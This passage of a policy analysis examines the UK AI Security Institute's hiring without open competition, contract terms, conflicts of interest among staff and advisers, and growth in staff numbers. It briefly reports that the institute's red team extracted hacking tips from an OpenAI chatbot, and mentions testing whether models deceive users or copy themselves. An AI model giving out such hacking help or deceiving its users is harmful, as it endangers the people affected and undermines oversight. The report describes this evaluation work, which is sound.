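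The Commission evidently counts the technical talent allowance as salary when it decides whether an appointment needs approval, since its published lists include AISI research engineers, whose base salary in 2025 was at most £68,770. AISI leaves the allowance out when it calculates researchers' pensions. Because DSIT paid its engineers more than the standard scales, their appointments came under a control designed for directors.

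### What DSIT asked for in 2024

AISI went to the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to a much faster process. According to the Commission's published account, the industry norm is one week from application to onboarding. The Commission gives no source for this figure, which probably came from AISI. It is hard to believe for a whole hire, since most people with a job have to work a notice period. A week from application to offer is more plausible for a lab that badly wants someone.

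AISI could not have matched that speed even with an exception, because every recruit still has to pass the basic security checks and many go through several interviews. An exception means AISI does not have to advertise the job, sift every application against the same criteria, or wait for a panel to rank everyone.

DSIT's business case argued that the team had to be set up and operate quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that the roles needed specialised AI and technical skills that could not be found across government. These arguments correspond to the Civil Service Commission's requirement, in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, that a department explain why a competition is not possible and why the civil service does not already have the skills.

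The argument about skills is sound for most of AISI's research posts, but it only shows that AISI had to recruit outsiders, and open competition is the normal way to do that. The case for an exception therefore depends on urgency. Urgency was easier to argue in 2023, when the Taskforce had a summit to prepare for and almost no staff, than in October 2025, when AISI was nearly two years old and still reporting new exceptions.

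AISI was also running competitions in the same period. In January 2024 it was directing applicants for research engineer and research scientist posts to Civil Service Jobs, and from June to December that year it advertised for senior software engineers. Competition was clearly possible for these jobs, but DSIT could still reasonably claim that some good candidates would not wait for it. That is a weaker claim than the Commission's guidance seems to require, although it may well meet the broader test in the Act.

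### How a class approval works

Before the agreement, DSIT had to send the Commission a separate business case for each person above the salary threshold and wait for an answer before appointing them. The Commission solved this with a class approval, which gives a department permission for a set number of exceptions of one kind before it has chosen the people. (A bulk approval covers a group of people the department has already named.) AISI could then choose a candidate, check that she and the job met the conditions, make the offer, and report the appointment afterwards.

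Section 12 and Exception 1 already allowed AISI to skip open competition for anyone the Commission agreed to. The class approval saves AISI from having to ask the Commission each time.

The Commission called the approach novel and began with a pilot for "a small number of individuals". It set conditions, which it calls guardrails, on the type of role and on how AISI recruited, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly on whom it appointed. When the Commission was satisfied with the reports, it increased DSIT's allowance of exceptions, a process it describes as "earned autonomy". The Commission does not appear to have published the full conditions, or the size of the allowance before or after the increase.

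AISI's use of Exception 1, for temporary appointments, is a little odd because Exception 4 is specifically for highly specialist skills. The Ministry of Defence used Exception 4 for its chief data and AI officer, whose appointment it extended by 12 months in October 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). But departments rarely use Exception 4. The Commission received only five requests for it in 2024–25, compared with 180 for Exception 1. Exception 1 also has a practical advantage for AISI, because people appointed under it can later become permanent through Exception 10.

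The Commission issued ten class approvals in 2024–25. One allowed the Ministry of Defence to bring in Australian secondees for up to five years as part of the AUKUS submarine programme, and another allowed the Cabinet Office to borrow digital specialists from outside organisations for up to two years.

### Fifteen names in six months

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) is the best evidence on AISI's use of the scheme, and lists appointees by name and job title. The list for April to September 2025 has 33 entries from four departments and agencies. Fifteen are AISI appointments, all made under Exception 1 for 24 months.

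| Kind of post | Number | Job titles |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 7 | Research Engineer (2), Lead Research Engineer, Software Engineer (2), Software Engineering Lead, Software Engineering Manager |
| Research | 5 | Head of Alignment, Head of Testing, Research Lead, Senior Research Scientist, Societal Resilience Data Scientist |
| Other | 3 | Technical Programme Manager, Technical Engagement Lead, Chief Information Security Officer |

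The other 18 entries are all secondments. Twelve are lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority, mostly for five months, and four are academics seconded to the Foreign Office. The Commission counts secondments as exceptions even when a department has chosen the secondee through an open competition. The Commission says it has rolled AISI's approach out to other organisations, but only the advance permission had spread by then. In that half-year, no other body on the list had used a class approval to put outsiders directly on the government payroll without competition.

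Several of the job titles do not fit well with the business case's claim that nobody in government has the skills. No other department would employ a head of alignment, but many employ software engineers, programme managers and heads of information security. AISI's 2026 advert for a software engineer did not require any knowledge of AI models. AISI may have wanted unusually good people for these posts, or people who had built systems for AI research, but that is a different argument.

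Fifteen is a minimum because the list leaves out everyone paid less than the Pay Band 2 minimum, whom DSIT could appoint alone. It would also leave out anyone whose name the Commission withheld for confidentiality, which is a real possibility at an institute that works on national security.

Replies to freedom of information requests show some of those lower-paid appointments. In its *Response* (2024) of 30 August, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported 16 appointments by exception in July and August 2024. It called that number typical and said that many recent exceptions were for AISI technical staff on short contracts. A second *Response* (2024) listed 15 posts filled between 4 July and 19 August, five of them by AISI technical staff. Four of these were Senior Executive Officers, the grade below Grade 7, and the fifth was a Grade 7. AISI's base salaries suggest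 that the four were at Level 4 and below the threshold, while the Grade 7 was probably above it and would have needed the Commission's approval.

Exceptions appear to have been a major route into AISI's better-paid technical jobs, alongside open competition, but it is difficult to turn these figures into a share of staff. If AISI appointed 15 people every six months on 24-month contracts, and they all stayed, about 60 would be in post at any time, more than half of the technical staff AISI had in June 2026. But one half-year may not be typical, and the earlier intake was probably smaller because AISI's allowance had grown since the pilot.

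In 2024–25 the Commission considered 49 requests from all departments for temporary appointments at this salary level, including extensions. AISI alone reported almost a third of that number in half a year.

These appointments are easy to miss because the Commission publishes two separate lists. The Civil Service Commission's *Operational transparency note November 2025* (2025) explains that a monthly list covers exceptions the Commission has approved individually, and a half-yearly list covers class and bulk approvals. The monthly list for October 2025 has eight DSIT appointments, none of them at AISI. Yet AISI notified the Commission of six appointments on 24 October alone, and these appear only in the half-yearly list. AISI seems to send its notifications in batches, so the dates are not a reliable guide to when people started work.

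### After the 24 months

A researcher whose contract is about to end can leave, win an advertised job, or hope that AISI extends the contract or makes her permanent.

The Commission must approve any extension past two years, and it usually does. In 2024–25 it considered 49 requests to extend appointments at Pay Band 2 or the equivalent salary, approving 41 as submitted and 6 in part, and refusing 2. For posts below that level, it received 233 requests to go beyond two years or beyond a term it had already agreed, and approved 216 in full. A class approval can also cover extensions, so AISI might not need to apply for each person.

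To make someone permanent under Exception 10, a department has to assess them through a process that the Commission has approved as fair and based on merit. The assessment is not open, because the department considers only people it has already appointed. A researcher could therefore join AISI in a temporary job and become a permanent civil servant two years later without ever competing against the public. The Commission considered 39 Exception 10 cases across the civil service in 2024–25.

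That would be lawful, and it might be sensible, since two years of work is better evidence of ability than an interview. But it would weaken the argument that an exception does little harm because it is temporary. Most of the contracts of AISI staff on the 2025 list will end in 2027, and those of people appointed on similar terms in the 2024 pilot would have ended during 2026. Neither AISI nor the Commission appears to have published how many of the 2024 group left, stayed on extended contracts or became permanent.

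### The legal basis of the 2023 appointments

The class approval cannot explain how the Taskforce hired its first researchers, because AISI did not approach the Commission until 2024. DSIT had four lawful routes in 2023:

- It could run a quick open competition for a post at any salary.
- It could appoint someone below the Pay Band 2 minimum, then £97,000, for up to two years under Exception 1 on its own authority.
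- It could appoint someone above that salary under Exception 1 if the Commission approved her case individually.
- It could bring people in on secondment, as it did with Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, or pay them as consultants, in which case the Act would not apply.

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report does not name the legal basis for any appointment. However, Hogarth wrote in it that the rules on later employment would apply to appointees "when their term comes to an end", which suggests that he thought of all the jobs as fixed-term. Together with the short contracts in the early adverts, this makes Exception 1 the most likely route for the researchers who were not secondees. Who had to approve them would then have depended on their salary. The institute's first adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, so DSIT could probably have hired the more junior researchers on its own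 authority and would have needed the Commission's agreement for the others.

Until October 2024 the Commission published the names of higher-paid appointees once a year, so any researcher whom it approved individually in 2023 should be in the annual publication for 2023–24. For appointments below the pay threshold, DSIT would have to release its own files. The class approval makes it less likely that DSIT was ignoring the rules in 2023, because it would then have been risky to invite the regulator to look closely at its recruitment a year later.

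### The Director and the Chief Research Officer

AISI recruited differently for its top job, advertising publicly for a Director in June 2026 and stating that it recruited "by merit on the basis of fair and open competition". Applicants sent a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates had a fireside chat, a take-home task and a session with staff before a panel interview. The usual reserve list and right to complain to the Commission applied. The successful candidate had to agree to an expected stay of three years, though this was not a contractual term.

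The AI Security Institute advertised for a Chief Research Officer at the same time and through the same stages, with an expected stay of one year. In the advert, AISI told applicants who did not meet the civil service nationality rules that it might still be able to progress their applications through "an alternative appointment route", subject to approval. This could mean a ministerial certificate for a foreign national or an appointment by exception. AISI was prepared to begin with an open competition even for the post that needed the rarest skills and paid the most.

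The institute sometimes hired software engineers without open competition, but it held an open competition for its Director, and there were good reasons to do so. The Director has to answer to ministers, deal with the intelligence agencies and manage a large budget, and an appointment without competition would have attracted much more suspicion. The likely candidates were also more patient, because senior officials and government advisers know how civil service recruitment works and few of them have a job offer from a lab that needs a quick answer.

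The competition was also reasonably quick. The candidate pack is dated 3 June, and Henry de Zoete was in the job by August. If he was hired through that competition, as seems almost certain, it took less than three months from advert to appointment. That is short for such a senior post, even for a candidate who was already known. It suggests that AISI can run a fast open competition when it gives the task enough attention. Running one for each of 30 engineers a year would take much more administrative work, though AISI could recruit several from a single advert.

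### Whether standards fell

Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, wrote in its January 2026 account that it had helped AISI by applying the Principles with judgement and flexibility, "not by lowering standards". Whether standards were lowered depends on which standards she means.

Jobs at AISI are probably harder to get than those filled through the ordinary process. AISI's selection process is more demanding, and the Civil Service Commission made technical and behavioural interviews a condition of the scheme. Many applicants who could pass the ordinary process would fail AISI's.

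The legal standard is different, because the Recruitment Principles define merit by comparison. The job must go to the best person available, and the department can identify that person only by advertising the vacancy publicly and assessing everyone who applies. A technical interview can show that a researcher is good enough, but not that she is better than people who never heard about the job. Appointments by exception are meant to skip that comparison, so in this sense the Commission did relax the standard for a limited group of posts.

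How much AISI gave up in practice depends on how it found these people. A department can still advertise a post that it fills under an exception. In spring 2024 AISI publicly advertised a technical post whose contract types included "Temporary (not fair and open)", and it has since taken applications for technical roles through its own website. The class approval list would not show whether a person answered a public advert and beat dozens of other applicants, in a process that lacked only the formal order of merit, or got a message from a friend at AISI and was the only candidate.

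The Commission's audit of DSIT is little help in assessing the institute's recruitment, because the rating covers the whole department and auditors sampled six recruitment campaigns and six exceptions in each organisation. In 2024–25 the Commission rated DSIT "fair", the second-best of its four ratings. It gave the same rating to 19 of the 38 other organisations that had a full audit.

### Patronage and narrow networks

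Any exception to open competition raises the suspicion that jobs are going to people with the right connections, as they often did before the civil service recruited on merit. That suspicion was strong in the summer of 2024, just after Labour won the general election. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* (2024) reported that the Commission had launched two reviews after concern about high-profile appointments of people with links to the party. One exception that July at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was for a director general, Emily Middleton, whose appointment the Commission approved under Exception 1, the one AISI uses for its engineers. DSIT later had to answer a freedom of information request for its application to the Commission and their correspondence.

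The review by the Civil Service Commission (2024) covered only appointments that departments had made on their own authority. The Commission was largely satisfied, though it found that departments had occasionally failed to justify an exception fully or to explain its length. The review did not cover AISI's better-paid recruits because their appointments needed prior approval.

AISI's hiring is probably not patronage in the old sense. There is no sign that ministers chose its researchers, and a two-year job at a fraction of lab pay would be a poor reward for a political friend. The pay argument is weaker for recruits from universities or non-profits, for whom £105,000 may be a large rise.

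Recruiting from a narrow network is a more realistic danger. The field is small, and the Taskforce found some of its first recruits through researchers who told their contacts to apply. People from the same few labs, universities and training programmes may also agree about which risks matter most, and AISI advises ministers on that question. Open competition would give a capable engineer at a bank who knows nobody at AISI the same chance to apply, but it would not remove the problem, since many of the same people would apply and win.

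Critics can also object that the Commission is judging its own scheme. It designed the conditions with AISI, decides how many exceptions AISI may make, checks compliance, and published an article about the scheme's success that quotes its chief executive and AISI's Jade Leung. In 2024–25 it refused none of the 126 new requests for exceptions at Pay Band 2 or the equivalent salary, although it approved 12 only in part. Departments may drop weak cases after an informal conversation, so a low refusal rate does not prove that the Commission is lenient. The Commission began publishing its list monthly, and its audit committee reviewed how it handles exception requests, but that committee is part of the Commission.

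### The case for the scheme

The Commission can point out that the class approval list names people, so anyone can look up their earlier work and judge whether they seem qualified. Reporters could also use the names to start checking for friends of ministers. When DSIT released details of the AISI staff it had appointed on its own in summer 2024, it withheld their names as personal data, although the people on the class approval list are no more senior in grade.

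Open competition also has a poor record of bringing outsiders into senior posts. In the competitions that Commissioners chaired in 2024–25, 74% of appointees were already civil servants. Those were mostly jobs for directors, so the comparison with engineers is loose, but the exceptions have helped AISI hire people whom the ordinary process might have lost. Without temporary appointments, AISI might have bought their work through consultancy contracts, which the Commission does not regulate.

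On this evidence, the scheme is easier to defend for researchers with a lab offer and skills that government lacks than for software engineers, programme managers and a head of information security. AISI could reasonably fill the other posts through a well-run competition and keep its exceptions for the researchers.

### Evidence that would settle the argument

AISI uses a commercial recruitment system, so it probably already has most of the relevant figures. The most useful comparison would be the time from application to first day for people appointed by exception and for those who came through open competition. Urgency is a strong argument for the exceptions if they save two months, but it fails if they save only a week or two, because security checks take longer than that.

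AISI could also publish how many people it considered for each exception, whether it advertised the job, and how many of its appointees existing staff had recommended. The worry about hiring through networks would mostly go away if AISI had considered ten serious candidates for each post, but would be confirmed if it had considered only one. The Commission could publish the conditions, the size of the allowance, and any breaches by AISI.

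The quality of the recruits will be easier to judge if AISI puts its temporary engineers into open competitions for permanent posts when their contracts end. If they win about as often as other strong applicants, AISI's interviews were probably a good substitute for the ordinary process. That comparison won't be possible if AISI makes them permanent through Exception 10 instead.

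## Conflicts of interest when evaluators come from the companies they evaluate

AISI tests models made by the companies it most wants to hire from, and its researchers may later work for those companies. A researcher could be lenient towards an old employer out of loyalty, or towards a future one in the hope of a job. She might also own shares in a company whose model she is testing. Rules on personal conduct can deal with some of these conflicts, but AISI would still be able to test unreleased models only if the companies agreed to share them.

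### Access by consent

In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government announced that AI companies had committed to give the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. The commitment was voluntary. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that companies did not tell researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) how they trained their leading models. AISI has called itself an "independent technical partner to labs", but it has to ask companies for models that a regulator could demand.

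In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their latest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Neither company replied to Kelly's request for confirmation. The reported reason was unrelated to AISI's findings, since an American official described the request as standard policy for new frontier models. But a lab that disliked AISI's findings could withhold its next model just as easily.

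The published results do not suggest that fear of losing access has made AISI lenient. According to The New York Times, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot check whether it has softened or held back any findings.

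### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Taskforce would test. When announcing his June 2023 appointment, the government said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe, but it did not name the companies.

After the Lords communications committee questioned Hogarth in September, its chair wrote to DSIT for details. Munby (2023), the department's permanent secretary, replied on 19 October that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings and that the two of them had signed a joint statement on how to handle them. She declined to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, but offered to discuss it with the chair. She wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" measures for each holding, so some of the work was evidently unfinished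 four months after he started.

DSIT first published the terms on 18 October 2024, 16 months after Ian Hogarth's appointment, in a register titled *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). The February 2025 version covers five companies.

| Company | Business | What Hogarth did with his stake |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | Sold it |
| Conjecture | AI safety | Sold it |
| Lakera | Security for AI applications | Sold it |
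| Stability AI | Image-generating models | Kept it, but gave up any personal gain |
| Faculty | AI services | Sold it, although DSIT judged it outside the Taskforce's scope |

DSIT based the sale prices of the Taskforce chair's shares on their value in June 2023, not at the time of sale. If a stake was worth £100,000 when he became chair and £400,000 when he sold it, he would have received £100,000. The fixed price kept him from profiting if the Taskforce's work made an AI safety company more valuable. If it applied from his first day, he also had nothing to gain from a rise in the shares' value while waiting to sell. DSIT did not publish the sale dates or the buyers' names.

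The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported that it might soon reach $900 billion. Hogarth told the newspaper that the sale had been "expensive" but the right choice. It is unclear why he kept the Stability AI shares, though he may have been unable to find a buyer, since shares in a private company are often hard to sell. The holding was relevant to his public role in 2023, when Stability AI's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, gave evidence alongside him to the Lords committee, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

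Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, his venture capital fund. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope, and to give up any direct economic interest in them. The agreement makes an exception for collective funds in which he is only a minority passive investor, so he could still have a small indirect interest in such a company. He also promised to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information he learned as chair. DSIT can check his shareholdings much more easily than what he tells his partners.

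These are strict terms for an unpaid chair, but DSIT took too long to publish them. Secrecy may have been justified while he was negotiating the sales, but by the time DSIT published the register, AISI was nearly a year old and had already tested models from leading labs. The February 2025 version lists his term as ending on 9 December 2025. He was still chair in May 2026, so ministers must have extended it.

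### Shares and outside posts among the staff

DSIT published Hogarth's interests because ministers had appointed him directly, which brought him under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies. The code also covers the interests of close family. DSIT recorded in another adviser's register that the adviser's relative, a scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had been seconded to the department.

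Researchers employed as civil servants have no public register of this kind and come under DSIT's normal conflicts of interest policy. Under general civil service rules, officials must declare shares whose value their work could affect, and follow their department's instructions on whether to keep or sell them. DSIT does not appear to have published a specific rule for researchers with shares or options in a frontier lab.

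For a researcher who has left a lab with shares, the department has three main choices:

- **Exclude her from testing that company's models.** This leaves a gap, because a bad result for a competitor could also raise the value of her shares. To avoid any financial interest she would have to stay away from nearly all of AISI's testing.
- **Make her sell.** This removes the interest, but employees of private companies can often sell only when the company allows it.
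- **Fix the value of her shares on the day she joins, as DSIT did for Hogarth.** This works even if she can't sell yet, but it could cost her far more than the cut in salary. At the valuations The New York Times reported, a researcher who gave up $100,000 of Anthropic shares at early 2023 prices would have missed a gain of up to about $22 million, before any dilution from new shares.

A modest shareholding may not influence a researcher's judgement, because a single evaluation is unlikely to move the value of a large AI company much. But AISI's reports will be more convincing if readers know that the people who wrote them had nothing to gain. AISI could publish its rule on lab shares and how many staff it excludes from particular tests, without naming anyone. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes how Apollo Research, an early partner of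 the Taskforce, handles its own conflicts.

Professors and secondees still have another employer while they work for AISI, as Yarin Gal did with Oxford. A university post usually creates less of a conflict than a job at a lab, but labs also fund universities. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that Google had given $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who advised the Taskforce. Declaring such funding lets managers keep a professor away from a particular test but does not make the professor independent of the funder.

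A register also leaves out any interest that people do not declare. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Matt Clifford, who was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and later advised Keir Starmer on AI, did not declare a role at an AI investment fund. It also reported that DSIT had left out the investments of Entrepreneur First, which he co-founded, because it considered them commercially sensitive. One of the companies in which Entrepreneur First invested supplies the NHS, and Clifford said he had never been involved in any health policy that affected it.

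### Leaving for a lab

The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply when a civil servant leaves. Their aims include stopping officials from being influenced at work by the hope of a future job, and stopping a company from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring someone who knows its competitors' secrets.

A hypothetical Level 6 researcher on AISI's red team has a 24-month contract that ends on 31 March 2027. She has tested unreleased models from two companies, Lab A and Lab B. In February, Lab A offers her a job.

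1. She checks whether she needs permission. She does, because she has had official dealings with Lab A in the past two years and has seen commercially sensitive information about Lab B, its competitor.
2. She applies to her department before accepting the offer. Someone in her management chain normally countersigns the form.
3. The department decides. It can approve the move outright or set conditions, such as a waiting period, a ban on lobbying the government for Lab A, or a period in which she may not work on certain parts of its business.
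4. The department tells Lab A about any conditions.
5. The rules normally stop applying to her on 31 March 2028, a year after she leaves. In exceptional cases the department can extend this to two years for a particular role.

The one-year period assumes that DSIT classes her by her base salary, which is in the range for Grade 6 or 7. The rules apply for two years to senior civil servants and "equivalents". Her total pay of £125,000 or more is enough to count as director-level when the Civil Service Commission considers an appointment by exception. It is unclear whether the department would also treat her as senior when she leaves.

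The rules could stop an evaluator from going straight from testing Lab B's safeguards to building Lab A's. This also protects AISI, because Lab B might not share its next model if AISI's testers could take what they learned to a competitor. The rules could also stop her from lobbying her former colleagues. But she would still remember what she saw, and she could use much of it after a waiting period.

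The rules do less to control her conduct before she leaves. She applies under them only when she has a job in view, after finishing most of her tests. Managers would have to notice that she had gone easy on Lab A, which is hard when the work depends on judgement and persistence. Yet the hope of a job might make her tougher, since a lab's safety team has good reason to hire someone who can break its safeguards. Leniency is perhaps more likely when AISI decides whether to publish an embarrassing result or how strongly to word it.

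Any restrictions on her would probably remain confidential. Departments publish summaries of the advice they give to leavers at the two lowest senior grades, but not to those below. They also decide most applications themselves, according to the Civil Service Commission, which published its first audit of how they handle these cases on 17 September 2026. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reported that the Ethics and Integrity Commission wanted stronger rules and had called for sanctions to be explored, which suggests that existing penalties are weak.

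People who helped create the institute made the best-known moves to a lab that AISI tests. In September 2025 Rishi Sunak applied under the rules for former ministers to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to the *Business Appointment Application* (2025) from ACOBA, the committee that then advised on such moves.

A year later Clifford took a lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, the government's research funder. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked ministers whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford later gave up the ARIA post. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that nobody had accused him of impropriety, and that ARIA and Anthropic both said the barrier between his two roles had worked.

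An opinion piece in openDemocracy responded by calling for a legally required cooling-off period for people who leave policymaking for industry. AISI recruits researchers for two years on the understanding that they can return to industry, and few would come if the rule covered them and kept them out of work in their own field for another year or two.

In its *Rules of Practice* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, abolished its clearance rule for former staff, partly because the rule had made it harder to recruit economists and technologists. It also argued that the rule duplicated other laws, which still bind former staff. For AISI, a few months on full pay away from the competing lab's area of work would probably be a better compromise. Departments can already consider paying people during a waiting period, but they must consult the Cabinet Office first.

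### The criticism of a shared outlook

Some early critics worried less about money than about the recruits' beliefs. In October 2023, The Citizens (2023), a campaigning journalism group, described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected to the number of members linked to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing risks.

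Byline Times published the findings on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The article named four people:

- **David Krueger** had helped Mila obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism.
- **Paul Christiano** had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. His Alignment Research Center was now a partner of the Taskforce.
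- **Bengio** ran an institute that took money from Google.
- **Clifford** had co-founded a company whose investors included two founders of DeepMind.

DSIT did not respond when asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI or what its conflicts policy meant in practice. Byline Times did not report replies from any of the four.

The article treats commercial ties and effective altruism as one problem, although they would tend to bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Someone with a stake in OpenAI has a reason to play down the dangers of its models, while someone who fears an AI catastrophe may overstate them. Byline Times connected the two by arguing that talk of future disaster benefits large companies, because it distracts from the harm they do now and justifies rules that keep out smaller competitors. That is a possible motive for the companies, but it does not fit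 AISI's record well, since AISI cannot make rules and has repeatedly shown that the largest companies' safeguards fail.

The complaint about priorities is stronger. In 2023 the government also disbanded a board of eight independent experts who had been expected to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms, The Record reported in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. In 2025 AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, criticised the idea that superintelligent AI is a danger that dwarfs every other problem. It cited Britain's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, as one sign of where the money was going.

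Ministers and Hogarth responded to the complaint about priorities but not the one about recruits. When peers asked Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, whether the government had shifted from promoting AI to worrying about safety after it set up the Taskforce, he suggested that this might be a "false dichotomy", according to UK Parliament's transcript. When the government announced in February 2025 that AISI would not work on bias, Hogarth said its focus "from the start has been on security", Fortune (2025) reported. That is only partly true, because the Taskforce and the institute's founding paper had both included AI's effects on society in their scope.

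The best defence of the early recruits is that hardly anyone else had the skills. In 2023 few people outside the labs had tested whether a large model could deceive its users or copy itself, and most of those who had took up the work because they worried that models could. If the Taskforce had turned them away, it would have had to rely more on people straight from the labs, whose financial conflicts were worse. Academics such as Neil Lawrence knew machine learning well, but the Taskforce had less than five months to prepare for a summit, which left little time to train anyone in a new kind of testing.

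This defence is convincing for the people who ran the tests but much weaker for the choice of which risks to test, because judging whether fraud, discrimination or engineered viruses should come first does not require experience of frontier AI. The defence has also weakened since 2023, because AISI now has time to train people and hires engineers who have never worked on AI models. AISI has described its advisory board, which includes Bengio, as made up of "national security and machine learning leaders". Adding people who study consumer harm, policing or employment would broaden the advice it gets on priorities without making its technical jobs harder to fill.

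## Growth, targets and staff losses, 2024 to 2026

AISI had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) also put the technical team at over 100. The total including policy and operations staff is less certain. AISI gave it as around 250 in its March 2026 advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* and as approximately 200 in its June advert for a Director.

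| Date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Hogarth |
| February 2024 | 24 | Researchers | UKTN, citing DSIT |
| February 2024 | Roughly 200 | Officials in AISI and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate together | Parallel Parliament |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers | AISI |
| March 2026 | Around 250 | All AISI staff | AI Safety Institute |
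| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | "Employees", probably technical staff only | The New York Times |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |
| June 2026 | Approximately 200 | All AISI staff | AI Security Institute |

AISI is unlikely to have lost a fifth of its staff between March and June 2026. The Director advert describes the institute's achievements "in less than two years", although it was more than two and a half years old by then, so some of the text was probably out of date and the figure of 200 may have been too. The March figure may also have included secondees, contractors or unfilled posts. Either way, technical staff made up between 40% and 50% of the institute.

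The figure of 200 officials for February 2024, which a minister gave to Parliament, covers both AISI and the department's AI policy teams. Comparing it with the 200 of June 2026 would wrongly suggest that AISI had not grown. The growth from 23 to 100 may also be slightly overstated, because the 2024 figures are for researchers, while AISI's technical posts now include software engineers and programme managers.

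### Whether AISI met its targets for 2024

In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that AISI aimed to have a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. UKTN reported that, according to DSIT, AISI had 24 researchers and would aim to triple that number, which would make 72. Hogarth's figure is probably the better guide to what AISI planned, because it is more precise and he was closer to the hiring. DSIT may have counted a wider group or chosen a more impressive way to describe the target.

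AISI does not appear to have published a headcount for December 2024, so its year-end headcount has to be estimated. On 20 May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers. To reach 50 by the end of the year it needed to add about 2.7 people a month, and to reach 72 about 5.7. It had been adding at least two a month since February.

Hiring seems to have been a little faster that summer. DSIT's replies to freedom of information requests list five AISI technical appointments by exception between 4 July and 19 August, or about 3.3 a month, and AISI was also recruiting through open competition. At 3.3 a month, AISI would have had about 55 technical staff by the end of 2024, before departures. AISI added around 70 people between May 2024 and June 2026, just under three a month, and at that pace it would have had 51 at the end of 2024.

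AISI probably came close to the lower end of Hogarth's target and may have met it. It almost certainly did not triple its team by December, since at the average pace it would not have reached 72 until summer 2025. Six weeks of appointments are a small sample, though, and growth may have come in bursts.

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), another new government unit, fell short of a similar target. It builds AI tools for public services and began with 30 employees in November 2023, the same month AISI began. Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, reported that i.AI had just over 40 staff at the start of September 2024, a little over 60% of its intended size. A minister later told MPs that the intended size was 70 and that i.AI had paused recruitment for the general election, according to Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*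 (2024).

i.AI grew by about one person a month over those ten months, while AISI grew at least twice as fast in the spring. Both units had to follow the same Act, but i.AI moved to DSIT only partway through 2024, so for most of those months the two had different ministers. AISI's higher pay may account for the difference, but it is unclear how i.AI's salaries compared, and i.AI was not offering the chance to test unreleased models. The election may also have affected them differently, as AISI was advertising for senior software engineers from June.

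### The San Francisco office

AISI announced in May 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco to work closely with the American government and to recruit, or in Hogarth's words to "tap global talent", on both sides of the Atlantic. He told readers that AISI would soon open posts in Silicon Valley.

A San Francisco office made sense for recruiting because many of the people AISI wanted lived nearby. They could have joined without moving their families or getting a British visa, which would have made a two-year contract much easier to accept.

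An office in San Francisco would still have had to compete with the many AI labs headquartered there, with a top technical salary worth about $195,000. Researchers working in California would also have had difficulty getting security clearance, because they would never build up the years of residence in Britain that it requires. The office would have suited work on published models and open research better than work with secret material.

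Two days after the announcement, Sunak called a general election, which his party lost in July. By autumn 2026 there was no sign of the office in AISI's recruitment. Its careers page listed London and government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford and Bristol as possible bases. All eight listings on its job board on 12 October were in London. AISI may have opened the office and closed it, kept a small presence that does not recruit, or dropped the plan. It does not appear to have explained which.

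AISI still needs an office in San Francisco. An office there might have let it keep Geoffrey Irving, who left to return to the Bay Area, as more than an adviser.

### How long people stay

AISI evidently tracks its turnover. In January 2026 it advertised for a *People Data Lead* to take charge of its data on headcount, joiners, leavers, progression and pay, and to replace most of its manual spreadsheets. Neither AISI nor DSIT appears to have published how many people leave each year.

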